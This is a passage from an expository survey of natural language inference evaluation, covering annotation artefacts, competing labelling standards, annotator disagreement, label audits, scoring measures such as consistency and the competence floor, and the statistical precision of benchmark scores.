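Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is one third in SNLI. If a word occurs 100 times and 40% of those occurrences are labelled contradiction, z is 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times with the same share, z is 14. Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI at once requires a z of about 5, so the same slight preference counts as an artefact only for the more common word. Tests therefore tend to find more artefacts in larger data sets.

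Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove an artefact, because the writers' preference remains. Suppose a word would otherwise appear equally often with each of two labels, but writers discard half of their ideas that pair it with one of them. The word will then have the other label two thirds of the time, however many items they write.

The words with the highest z in SNLI include "for" and "to", which are tied to neutral, and "there" and "near", which are tied to entailment. None of them looks suspicious. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared the words most strongly tied to a label with those least tied to it. The model's average probability for the label was between 8 and 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

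Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this groups together two kinds of word. The name of a film's director is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it. But "not" is necessary for the contradiction between "The differential will not grow" and a premise about a differential that compounds over time. A model should therefore respond to "not", and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

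In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that correlation is a poor guide to relevance. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will be correlated with praise although it doesn't make a review positive. "Isn't" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but it will be uncorrelated with the label if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Even when writers aren't biased, ordinary words will nearly always show some correlation with the label. "Delicious", for example, goes with praise unless people write "isn't delicious" just as often as "is delicious". Eisenstein concludes that somebody who knows the task has to decide which correlations matter.

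Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing single words would be enough. For example, a data set might contain four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs and fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require a negative "very good", and if every combination were balanced, there would be nothing left to learn. They also think that models need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and that models could not learn these from perfectly balanced data.

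These objections convincingly counter the claim that every correlated word is a fault, and the case for balancing all training data. They are weaker for a diagnostic set, which is meant for testing models rather than training them. Its makers can balance the words they know are likely to be used as clues to the label, as HANS does by using the same nouns and verbs in entailments and non-entailments. They can also treat a high z as a reason to look at the items rather than as proof of an artefact.

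To balance a clue such as word overlap across labels, test makers have to vary something else, which may itself be difficult for a model. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with HANS. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments right, compared with 93.6% of MultiNLI's own non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words come from the premise. The comparison isn't exact, because overlap in HANS is complete, but some of the difference probably comes from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors".

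## Deciding the correct label

A test set can be free of clues and still have wrong labels. Its makers need a standard for deciding when a hypothesis follows from a premise, and two are common. Under the strict standard, a hypothesis is entailed only if it must be true whenever the premise is. Under the ordinary-reader standard, it is entailed if a sensible person who read the premise would conclude that it is true.

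Arkoudas and Batzoglou mention a textbook pair on which the two standards differ. The premise is "Some students managed to pass the exam", and the hypothesis is that some students did not pass. As with Jo and the cake in IMPPRES, most readers would infer the hypothesis, but the strict label is neutral.

The strict standard is broader than formal logic because it includes inferences that depend only on the meanings of words, such as the inference from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight". It excludes conclusions that are merely likely or that a speaker only hints at.

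### The exchange between Zaenen and Manning

The RTE organisers never fully chose between the standards. They accepted very probable inferences, but the guidelines that Poliak reprints also required the text to entail the hypothesis fully "in principle". Later guidelines let annotators assume common knowledge, for example that a company has a chief executive who is also an employee.

In *Local textual inference: can it be defined or circumscribed?* (2005), Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch wanted annotators to distinguish between what a text entails, what its author only implies, and what follows only with knowledge of the world. As Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues summarise the complaint, some RTE pairs require a great deal of world knowledge that not every speaker has, and the annotation doesn't distinguish these pairs from the rest. If a system gets such a pair wrong, its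 developers can't tell whether it misread the sentence or lacked a fact.

Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that local textual inference is hard to define, "but you know it when you see it". His standard was what a person "would be happy to infer from a piece of text". The judges should be awake, careful and moderately well informed, and should use the background knowledge they normally bring to reading. They should not be semanticists. Manning was thinking of applications such as programs that collect facts about companies, whose users don't care whether an inference is strictly logical. If a text says that Jorma Ollila held several posts at Nokia before "taking the helm" in 1992, such a program should record him as a chief executive of Nokia.

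This is a good argument for letting ordinary readers decide the labels of a benchmark meant for applications. It is a weaker reply to the request to mark what kind of inference each pair involves, because an expert can still do that after ordinary readers have labeled the pairs. Makers of diagnostic sets need those marks to interpret wrong answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object to what they call "entailment by democracy" because a model could score well by reproducing people's systematic mistakes in reasoning.

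### How far ordinary readers agree

Manning's standard works best if careful readers mostly reach the same conclusion. Bowman and colleagues collected five votes on each of a subset of SNLI pairs, and all five matched for only 58.3% of them. Agreement beyond chance was highest for contradiction (a kappa of 0.77) and lowest for neutral (0.60). If haste caused the disagreement, more votes should converge on one answer.

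Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested this in 2019. They took about 100 pairs from each of five collections, including SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE-2, and asked 50 crowd workers to rate each pair. The workers moved a slider between −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) and 50 (definitely true) instead of choosing a label. The ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the right answer if disagreement is only noise, and two humps if people understand the pair in two different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to most of the ratings and checked which one better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

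For most pairs, a curve with one hump was enough to describe the ratings. But for 20% of them, the fitted curve had a second hump that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the one-hump curve and the more complex curve differed, the more complex one usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Random mistakes would not repeat in this way. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

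In an experiment they call exploratory, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that readers disagreed more when given more context. They collected ratings for pairs of words, for the same words in sentences, and for the sentences with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance rose from 0.34 to 0.41 and then to 0.56. Paragraphs take more effort to read, which may explain some of the increase, but the result gives no reason to expect that longer premises would settle disputes.

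The choice of labels also changed BERT's accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs, which was 81.8% with the original labels and 68.7% with the majority view of the new raters. The size of this gap is uncertain because it comes from 100 pairs and the researchers had to divide the slider into three equal ranges to get labels.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) kept the three usual labels and collected 100 votes per pair. Its data set, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, all of which had received only three of five votes for their original label. To exclude careless workers, the researchers first gave applicants a test of five easy items, which about 40% failed. They also used roughly one in ten of the later items as checks with undisputed answers.

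The table gives four of the pairs, with the premises shortened. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Five original votes | 100 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 E, 2 N | 7 E, 93 N |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking two pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. | 2 E, 3 N | 94 E, 5 N, 1 C |
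| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 E, 2 N | 50 E, 50 N |
| Some men went out for a drink, and at the bar sat a blonde with a fabulous figure. | The men didn't appreciate her figure. | 3 C, 2 N | 56 C, 44 N |

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues chose pairs with weak agreement, so these percentages are not error rates for the two corpora. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI development set.

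Five votes are a small sample. Suppose that 7% of workers would choose entailment for the headphones pair, as in the new data, and that the writer intended it as an entailment. Entailment then needs two more votes from the four checkers to become the majority label, which would happen about 3% of the time. An outcome this unlikely for any one pair will still happen often in a collection of thousands.

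With 100 votes, the split is fairly stable. A separate group of 100 workers labeled 200 of the pairs from each corpus, and their majority matched the first group's for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues also compared the full splits using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The two groups were about 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI. The probabilities produced by BERT and eight similar models were at least 0.22 from the human votes on SNLI and 0.31 on MultiNLI. Giving every label a probability of one third did slightly better on MultiNLI, at 0.30. These models were trained to pick a single label, so it isn't surprising that they predicted the splits badly.

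The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs readers agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. Nie and colleagues question whether it is worth trying to improve accuracy on disputed pairs. When readers split almost evenly, a model is marked correct for guessing the label that slightly more of them chose.

### Audits of label errors

Some disputed labels are still wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "Ann began the book", which leave out what Ann began to do. A reader may conclude that Ann began reading it, without considering that she might be writing it. The paper attributes the crowd workers' disagreement to this difficulty imagining other scenarios, and argues that usually only one label is correct. This assumes the strict standard. The reader's conclusion might well be acceptable under Manning's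 standard, so auditors need to choose a standard before they count errors.

Researchers have audited SICK several times. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (*Textual Inference*, 2017) checked part of it by hand to test their own inference system on it. According to *MonaLog* (2019), their work and a follow-up produced a corrected set of 3,016 pairs, 409 of which (14%) have new labels. The auditors did not choose these pairs at random, so the 14% figure can't be applied to the rest of SICK.

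The correct label can be hard to decide when it is unclear whether two sentences describe the same thing. SNLI used captions to reduce this doubt. For a Japanese version of SICK, *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) told annotators to assume that both sentences describe the same situation. A program can also find some of the resulting labelling errors. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must contradict the first, so a pair labelled contradiction in one direction and neutral in the other has at least one wrong label.

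Better instructions may not be enough. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, conclude that neither the usual three labels nor a scale of probability is entirely suitable. Under the *Instructions for Inference Labeling* linked from their paper, annotators give each pair two labels, one as a judge in a court of law and one as a person on the street. If a man is laughing, the judge leaves open whether he is also crying, while the person on the street treats the two as contradictory. If John was running on the beach, the person on the street concludes that he was by the ocean, but the judge does not, because lakes also have beaches. This is close to what Zaenen and colleagues had asked for, although the labels record the standard of judgement and not the kind of knowledge involved.

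In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by having annotators reconsider their own labels. Four annotators labeled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, giving each pair as many labels as they thought right and justifying each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's justifications with the names removed and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts their own justification for it.

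In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator labeled this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reasoning. The label is therefore an error by this definition, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

Of the 878 labels, 129 (15%) were errors. The other 749 still averaged 1.5 per pair, so considerable disagreement remained. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only justifications that at least two of the other annotators accepted. Some of that last increase is automatic, because removing labels that others reject raises agreement. The error rate applies only to pairs chosen for their split votes. The annotators were one of the researchers and students of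 computational linguistics, not the kind of readers Manning had in mind.

This procedure took each annotator about 41 hours. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check the justifications instead. In VariErr's own tests, GPT-4 was better at finding errors than methods designed for that purpose, but worse than people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to the VariErr data to estimate how difficult each pair is and how annotators consistently differ. This could help distinguish annotators who make mistakes from those who always apply a stricter standard.

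A program can check the labels of strictly logical items. FOLIO is a set of English inference problems with translations into first-order logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports corrections to 8.4% of FOLIO's labels. The researchers used a theorem-proving program to check these corrections against corrected translations. They also tagged conclusions that depend on unstated background knowledge. Without such a tag, a reader who supplies the missing fact and a program that doesn't will reach different labels, even though neither is wrong.

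### What this means for a diagnostic set

Expert labels suit items based on a theory, because the theory determines the answer. They also help when items are hard to read, as with HANS, where linguists scored far higher than crowd workers. But models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI have learned from crowd workers' votes, and prompted models may be told that entailment means "most likely true". If these models are tested against strict labels, their scores partly reflect the difference between the standard they were given and the one used to label the test.

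Keeping only the items on which everyone agrees, as the RTE organisers did, gives cleaner labels but can remove the phenomenon being tested. For example, people disagree about whether "some" implies "not all". A test set on this topic that excluded every disputed pair would consist mostly of controls, such as pairs that test whether "all" rules out "none". Its makers would do better to keep the disputed pairs and publish both labels or the full count of votes.

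Test set builders also need to state the labeling standard in the instructions for both people and models. The guidelines in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal contracts, require annotators to ignore plausible interpretations, outside legal knowledge and common business practice. Annotators must also label doubtful cases neutral and flag them. Without the flag, "the contract leaves this open" and "I am not sure" would be recorded the same way.

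### When a model's error is a different standard

Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, argue that interpreting a model's performance requires knowing which notion of inference the labels capture. A single answer seldom reveals which notion the model's answers follow. If a model answers "entailment" to the pair about the exam, it may be drawing the conclusion an ordinary reader would, or it may just be responding to the similar wording. Related items can separate these explanations:

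| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict | Ordinary reader | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some students passed. | Some students did not pass. | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| Some students passed. | All the students passed. | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| Some students passed, perhaps all of them. | Some students did not pass. | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| All the students passed. | Some students did not pass. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |

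In the third row, "perhaps all of them" cancels the suggestion that some failed, so an ordinary reader no longer draws the conclusion. If a model's answers match the fourth column across many such groups, it is applying the ordinary-reader standard correctly, but two of every four answers would be errors under the strict standard. The last row is a control, where "entailment" is an error by either standard.

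With a prompted model, the makers can also change the instructions, for example by asking for a judge's answer and then for an ordinary person's. If the answers change only on pairs where the standards differ, the original prompt was probably the cause. A fine-tuned model has no instructions to change, but its makers can give people the instructions used for its training data and see whether they choose the same labels as the model.

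Some models may not follow either standard consistently. In tests of formal proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found answers in which the notion of correct reasoning or the verdict changed partway through. If a model's answers to matched pairs vary in this way, a difference in standards is a weak explanation for its errors.

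## Scoring a diagnostic set

Suppose a two-label set has 100 entailments and 100 non-entailments, and a model answers "entailment" every time. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. Accuracy by label, which is the share of items with a given gold label that the model gets right, reveals the pattern because it is 100% for entailments and 0% for non-entailments.

Suppose the 200 items form 100 minimal pairs, each with one entailment and one non-entailment. The table shows four imaginary models' scores on these items under five measures.

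| Model | Overall | Entailments | Non-entailments | Both items of a pair right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "entailment" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| understands half of the pairs and answers "entailment" to the rest | 75% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.58 |
| makes random errors on a quarter of the items | 75% | 75% | 75% | 56% | 0.50 |

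The last two models have the same overall accuracy. The model with random errors gets more pairs completely right, but the other has a higher correlation, so which is better depends on the score used.

### Labels, pairs and correlations

The organisers of PASCAL's first RTE challenge scored systems by overall accuracy and realised afterwards that this had hidden the fact that some systems found only 10% to 30% of the entailments. They suggested adding the F-measure, which for entailments is 2PR / (P + R). P (precision) is the share of the system's "true" answers that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of the entailments that it finds. Always answering "true" on a balanced set gives P = 0.5 and R = 1, so F = 0.67. No system in the challenge scored significantly higher.

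The challenge also had a confidence-weighted score. Each system could rank its answers from most to least confident, and the score averages its accuracy over the top one, the top two and so on, down to all n answers:

CWS = (1/n) × Σ (number correct among the top i answers) / i

A system that gets two of four answers right has a confidence-weighted score of 0.79 if it ranks the right ones first by confidence and 0.21 if it ranks them last. Stanford's team submitted two runs, and the one with lower accuracy (55.2% against 56.3%) had the higher confidence-weighted score (0.686 against 0.621).

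Minimal pairs allow a stricter score. *Consistency* is the share of groups in which the model gets every member right:

consistency = (groups with every member right) / (all groups)

Consistency, the share of groups in which a model labels every example correctly, depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the examples come in pairs and a model gets 80% of individual examples right, its consistency can be as high as 80%, when its errors always fall in the same pairs, or as low as 60%, when each error falls in a different pair. Consistency also depends on group size. A model that guesses between two labels gets 25% of pairs entirely right, but only about 6% of groups of four. Consistency suits contrast sets, and it is stricter than the gender parity score in SuperGLUE, which also gives credit when a model makes the same mistake on both examples in a pair.

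A set with unequal labels needs a different correction. For the GLUE diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues used R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient for three labels. With N items, of which the model gets C right, the standard formula is:

R₃ = (N × C − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(N² − Σ pₖ²)(N² − Σ tₖ²)]

Here pₖ is the number of times the model gives label k, tₖ is the number of items whose gold label is k, and each sum runs over the three labels. The numerator compares the number of right answers with the number expected if the model gave each label k pₖ times but ignored the sentences.

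On the GLUE set, always answering "entailment" gives 42% accuracy, and guessing at random in proportion to how often each label occurs gives about 35%. Both get an R₃ of 0. (For a constant answer the formula gives 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention.) For a model that used the labels in the same proportions as the set, the best baseline's R₃ of 0.28 would correspond to about 53% accuracy, and the human score of 0.80 to about 87%.

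R₃ is negative when a model does worse than chance. The best baseline scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers and −0.26 on restrictive modifiers, so its average of 0.28 doesn't show how well it did on either.

### The probability-operator benchmark

A July 2026 benchmark shows how much the choice of score can matter with recent models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 language models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A program filled fifteen templates with names and activities to make 14,320 prompts. The templates cover ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones.

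In one prompt, the premise is that Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The correct answer is "yes". Other prompts negate the question, as in "Is it false that Savir might be at the party?", which reverses the correct answer. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results are weak evidence of what these models can do when they reason at length.

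Inferences are valid or invalid and questions plain or negated, which gives four kinds of item. "Yes" is correct for valid inferences with plain questions and for invalid ones with negated questions. The main score is the worse of a model's accuracies on yes-items and no-items, which Hasan and colleagues call the competence floor:

Acc(yes) = ½ (valid, plain + invalid, negated)

Acc(no) = ½ (valid, negated + invalid, plain)

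floor = the smaller of Acc(yes) and Acc(no)

A model that always gives the same answer can score as low as 0, and guessing scores about 0.5. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Overall | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.818 | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.751 | 0.994 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.491 | 0.642 |
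| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.463 | 0.445 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.548 | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 |

Only nine of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and two of those, at 0.518 and 0.526, are too close to 0.5 to count as clear passes with so few templates. The floor helps detect models that give the same answer regardless of the item. Qwen 3 0.6B has a higher overall accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B, but only because it answers "yes" nearly all the time. Llama has no such preference and scores close to chance on all four kinds of item.

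The ranking of stronger models depends on which score is used. Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on overall accuracy but well behind on the floor. On plain questions alone, the worse of Opus's two accuracies is 0.870, far above Sonnet's 0.648.

Weighting also affects how models rank. Eleven of the fifteen templates are valid, so overall accuracy depends mostly on accuracy on valid inferences. When Hasan and colleagues weighted the four kinds of item equally, Gemma 4 12B fell from second place to seventh.

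The treatment of missing answers also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 61.5% of the prompts. Its accuracy is 20.2% if these count as errors, but about 52% on the prompts it did answer. Its accuracy also appeared to vary with the nationality of the names, mainly because it failed to answer 87% of prompts with Japanese names and 46% of those with Indian ones. Leaving unanswered pairs out of the score helped Pérez and Alfonseca's RTE program, which scored 49.5% on the whole test set but 70% in a run that answered only 19% of the pairs.

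### Checking the answer key

A score means little if the answer key is wrong. Hasan and colleagues give a logical formula for each pattern, but a model receives only the English prompt, which doesn't always match the formula. The table compares the answer key with shortened versions of the prompts.

| Premises | Conclusion | Key | Is the key right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savir is probably going. | Savir might go. | valid | yes |
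| Savir must be at the party. | Savir will probably be there. | valid | yes, unless "must" expresses an obligation |
| If Savir goes, Ashwin goes. Savir is probably going. | Ashwin is probably going. | valid | yes |
| If Savir goes, Ashwin goes. Ashwin is probably not going. | Savir is probably not going. | valid | yes for the prompt, no for the formula |
| If Savir goes, Ashwin goes. | Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir. | valid | yes for the prompt, no for the formula |
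| It is probable that Savir and Ashwin will go. | It is probable that Savir will go. | valid | yes |
| Savir will probably attend. | Savir will probably attend or give a presentation. | valid | yes |
| Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir. Savir is probably going. | Ashwin is probably going. | valid | yes |
| Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir. Savir is at least as likely to go as not. | Ashwin is at least as likely to go as not. | valid | yes |
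| Savir is probably going. | It is not probable that Savir won't go. | valid | only if "probably" means more than 50% |
| Savir will probably go. Ashwin will probably go. | It is probable that both will go. | invalid | yes |
| Savir might go. | Savir will probably go. | invalid | yes |
| Savir is probably going. | Savir is certain to go. | invalid | yes |

The two mismatches involve conditionals. The formula for the comparison of Savir and Ashwin is "probably (if A then B), so B is at least as likely as A". In logic, a material conditional is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Savir goes and no chance that Ashwin does. "If Savir goes, Ashwin goes" then has a 30% chance of being false, so it is probably true. But Ashwin is less likely to go than Savir, so the inference fails.

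Reading the conditional as a conditional probability doesn't solve the problem. If Savir goes 80% of the time, and Ashwin goes on three quarters of those occasions and never otherwise, then Ashwin probably goes if Savir does, but goes only 60% of the time overall.

The prompt states the conditional without "probably". If the conditional is certain, Ashwin goes whenever Savir does and is at least as likely to go, so "valid" is the right answer for the prompt. The inference from Ashwin's probable absence to Savir's is then also valid, but it can fail with "probably" in front of the conditional. For example, if there were a 40% chance that both go, a 40% chance that only Savir goes and a 20% chance that neither does, the conditional and Ashwin's absence would each have a probability of 60%, but Savir's absence would have a probability of only 20%.

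One other pattern, the inference from "probably" to "not probably not", depends on how "probable" is defined. Hasan and colleagues count a probability of at least 50% as probable, so at exactly 50%, going and not going are both probable and the inference fails. They describe this pattern and the comparison of likelihoods as contestable. When they recalculated the floors to allow for this, nine models were still above 0.5.

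A more serious problem affects the negated questions about invalid inferences. For example, if Savir *might* be at the party, is it false that Savir will probably be there? The correct answer in the key is "yes", as if the premise contradicted the conclusion. But the premise leaves the matter open, so a careful reader could answer "no" or ask for a third option. All the models in the table except Llama and Qwen score below 0.5 on these items, which reduces Opus 4.7's result from 0.870 on plain questions to a floor of 0.570.

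### How the wording of the question changes the score

Hasan and colleagues used five forms of question, each with a plain and a negated version. The table gives average accuracy over all the models.

| Plain question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
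| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

Scores hardly differ among the plain questions, but they are far lower for "Does it not follow that…?" English speakers often use this form to invite agreement, so "yes" means that the conclusion follows, but the answer key requires "no" when it does.

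Another comparison supports this explanation. Hasan and colleagues also asked "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", which have the same answer key as the versions with "incorrect" and "invalid". Average accuracy was 33.6% with "not" and 52.3% without it. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Negation reverses the key, so about 82.5% of Sonnet's answers would have been right for the plain question. It appears to have answered "Is it not correct?" as if it meant "Isn't it correct?"

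These readings can lower the floor of a model that reasons perfectly. Such a model might take "Does it not follow?" as an invitation to agree, and answer "no" to questions like "Is it false that…?" when the premises leave the matter open. It would get every plain question right. On negated questions, it would score 0.80 for valid inferences, missing one form in five, and 0.20 for invalid inferences, giving the expected answer only to "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" Its floor would be 0.60. Gemma 4 31B's results are close to this pattern, and it scored about 100% on the two questions that ask whether a conclusion is valid or invalid.

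The weaker models' low floors need another explanation. On plain questions alone, only ten of the 29 models scored above 0.5 on both valid and invalid inferences, and scores on these questions correlate at 0.90 with the full floors. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that many of the models tend to repeat one answer, but a floor of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

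The wording of the premises affected results even on plain questions. It doesn't follow from "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" that both probably will. Sonnet rejected this type of inference 96% of the time when it concerned two people at one event, but only 56% when it concerned one person doing two things. Qwen 3 14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4%. Qwen's score on a benchmark with only one of these templates would therefore depend heavily on which one it used.

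### How precise is a score?

The attitudes section of FraCaS has only 13 problems. If a system gets 10 of them right, its accuracy is 77%, but a slightly different choice of problems could easily have given another figure. A 95% confidence interval estimates how much. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 correct answers out of 13, the interval runs from about 50% to 92%. In MacCartney's version of FraCaS, the answer to 8 of the 13 problems is "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 62%, well inside the interval.

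Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the problems are independent. Six of the 13 are about whether a company called ITEL won a contract in 1992, and six others begin with the premise that Smith saw Jones sign a contract. A system that misreads either situation could get several problems wrong at once.

Larger sets can reveal smaller differences in accuracy. With the 800 pairs of the first RTE test, a system needed an accuracy above 53.5% to beat guessing at the 5% significance level, and above 54.6% at the 1% level. Several submitted runs did not reach the lower threshold.

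Adding items from the same template helps much less. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 such items right, the Wilson interval is about 88% to 92%. That is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the same sentence frame with other nouns and verbs, but not of its accuracy on the same phenomenon in a different frame.

Zhou and colleagues give the general formula. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N items is:

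Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of different items. It is zero if the answers vary independently, and large if the model tends to get items right or wrong together. If all items have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r, then a score on N items is as precise as a score on N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent items. With r = 0.1, 1,000 items give about the same precision as ten independent ones.

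The table compares HANS with other test sets in Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT runs, using standard deviations in percentage points.

| Test set | Actual variation between runs | Variation if items were independent |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SNLI, hard items | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Stress test on numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The two figures are far apart for the two diagnostic sets that programs generated from rules, but close for the hard SNLI items, a diagnostic set that people wrote one item at a time.

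### Variation between training runs

In the runs by Zhou and colleagues, the best and worst BERT models were about ten points apart on the stress test for numbers. To study this variation more closely, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

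All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. Their scores on some HANS non-entailments had almost nothing in common.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 41% | 70% |
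| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across the 100 BERT models, scores on all the lexical overlap non-entailments ranged from 5% to 55%. Differences between runs could therefore explain the whole gap between the original HANS result and Chien and Kalita's. A claim that BERT can't handle passives, however, holds for all 100 models.

Two training runs of equal ability can score differently because one happens to do better on the particular test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance variation from differences in ability on a paraphrase task, using 1,000 runs of each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 on the population that the test items came from. For the larger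 model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected differences in ability.

Chance on individual items can't explain how widely the models' HANS scores varied on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. With 1,000 items and a mean of 19%, independent chance variation would give a standard deviation of little more than one point, but the actual figure was 17. The models had learned different ways of treating these sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models that supports this. If training is pictured as a search for low ground in a landscape where height represents error, the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words ended up in separate valleys, so an average over both groups may not describe any actual model.

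Choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score doesn't solve the problem of variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on standard sets rose and fell together during training but were only weakly related to scores on most diagnostic sets. They also chose the version of each model that did best on 80% of a diagnostic set and tested it on the rest. BERT's mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the test on numbers, but HANS results still varied about as much between runs.

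Prompted models need no fine-tuning, so their scores don't vary between training runs. But their scores can vary just as much with the wording of the prompt, so a score from one wording is as incomplete as a score from one training run.

### What to report

A report of results on a diagnostic set should include at least:

- the number of items, templates and gold labels of each kind for every phenomenon, and the score from always giving the most common label;
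- accuracy for each phenomenon and label, with a table of how often the model gave each answer;
- consistency for minimal pairs or larger groups, with the group size and the score expected from guessing;
- the number of missing or unclear answers, and how they affect the score;
- the exact prompts, the accuracy for each wording, and a check that the key is right for the English text;
- for fine-tuned models, the number of training runs, the mean, the lowest and highest scores, and how the researchers chose which version of each model to test;
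- a confidence interval that treats items from the same template or source sentence as a group;
- the model's answer to every item, so that other people can calculate a different score.

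## What explains a failure or a success

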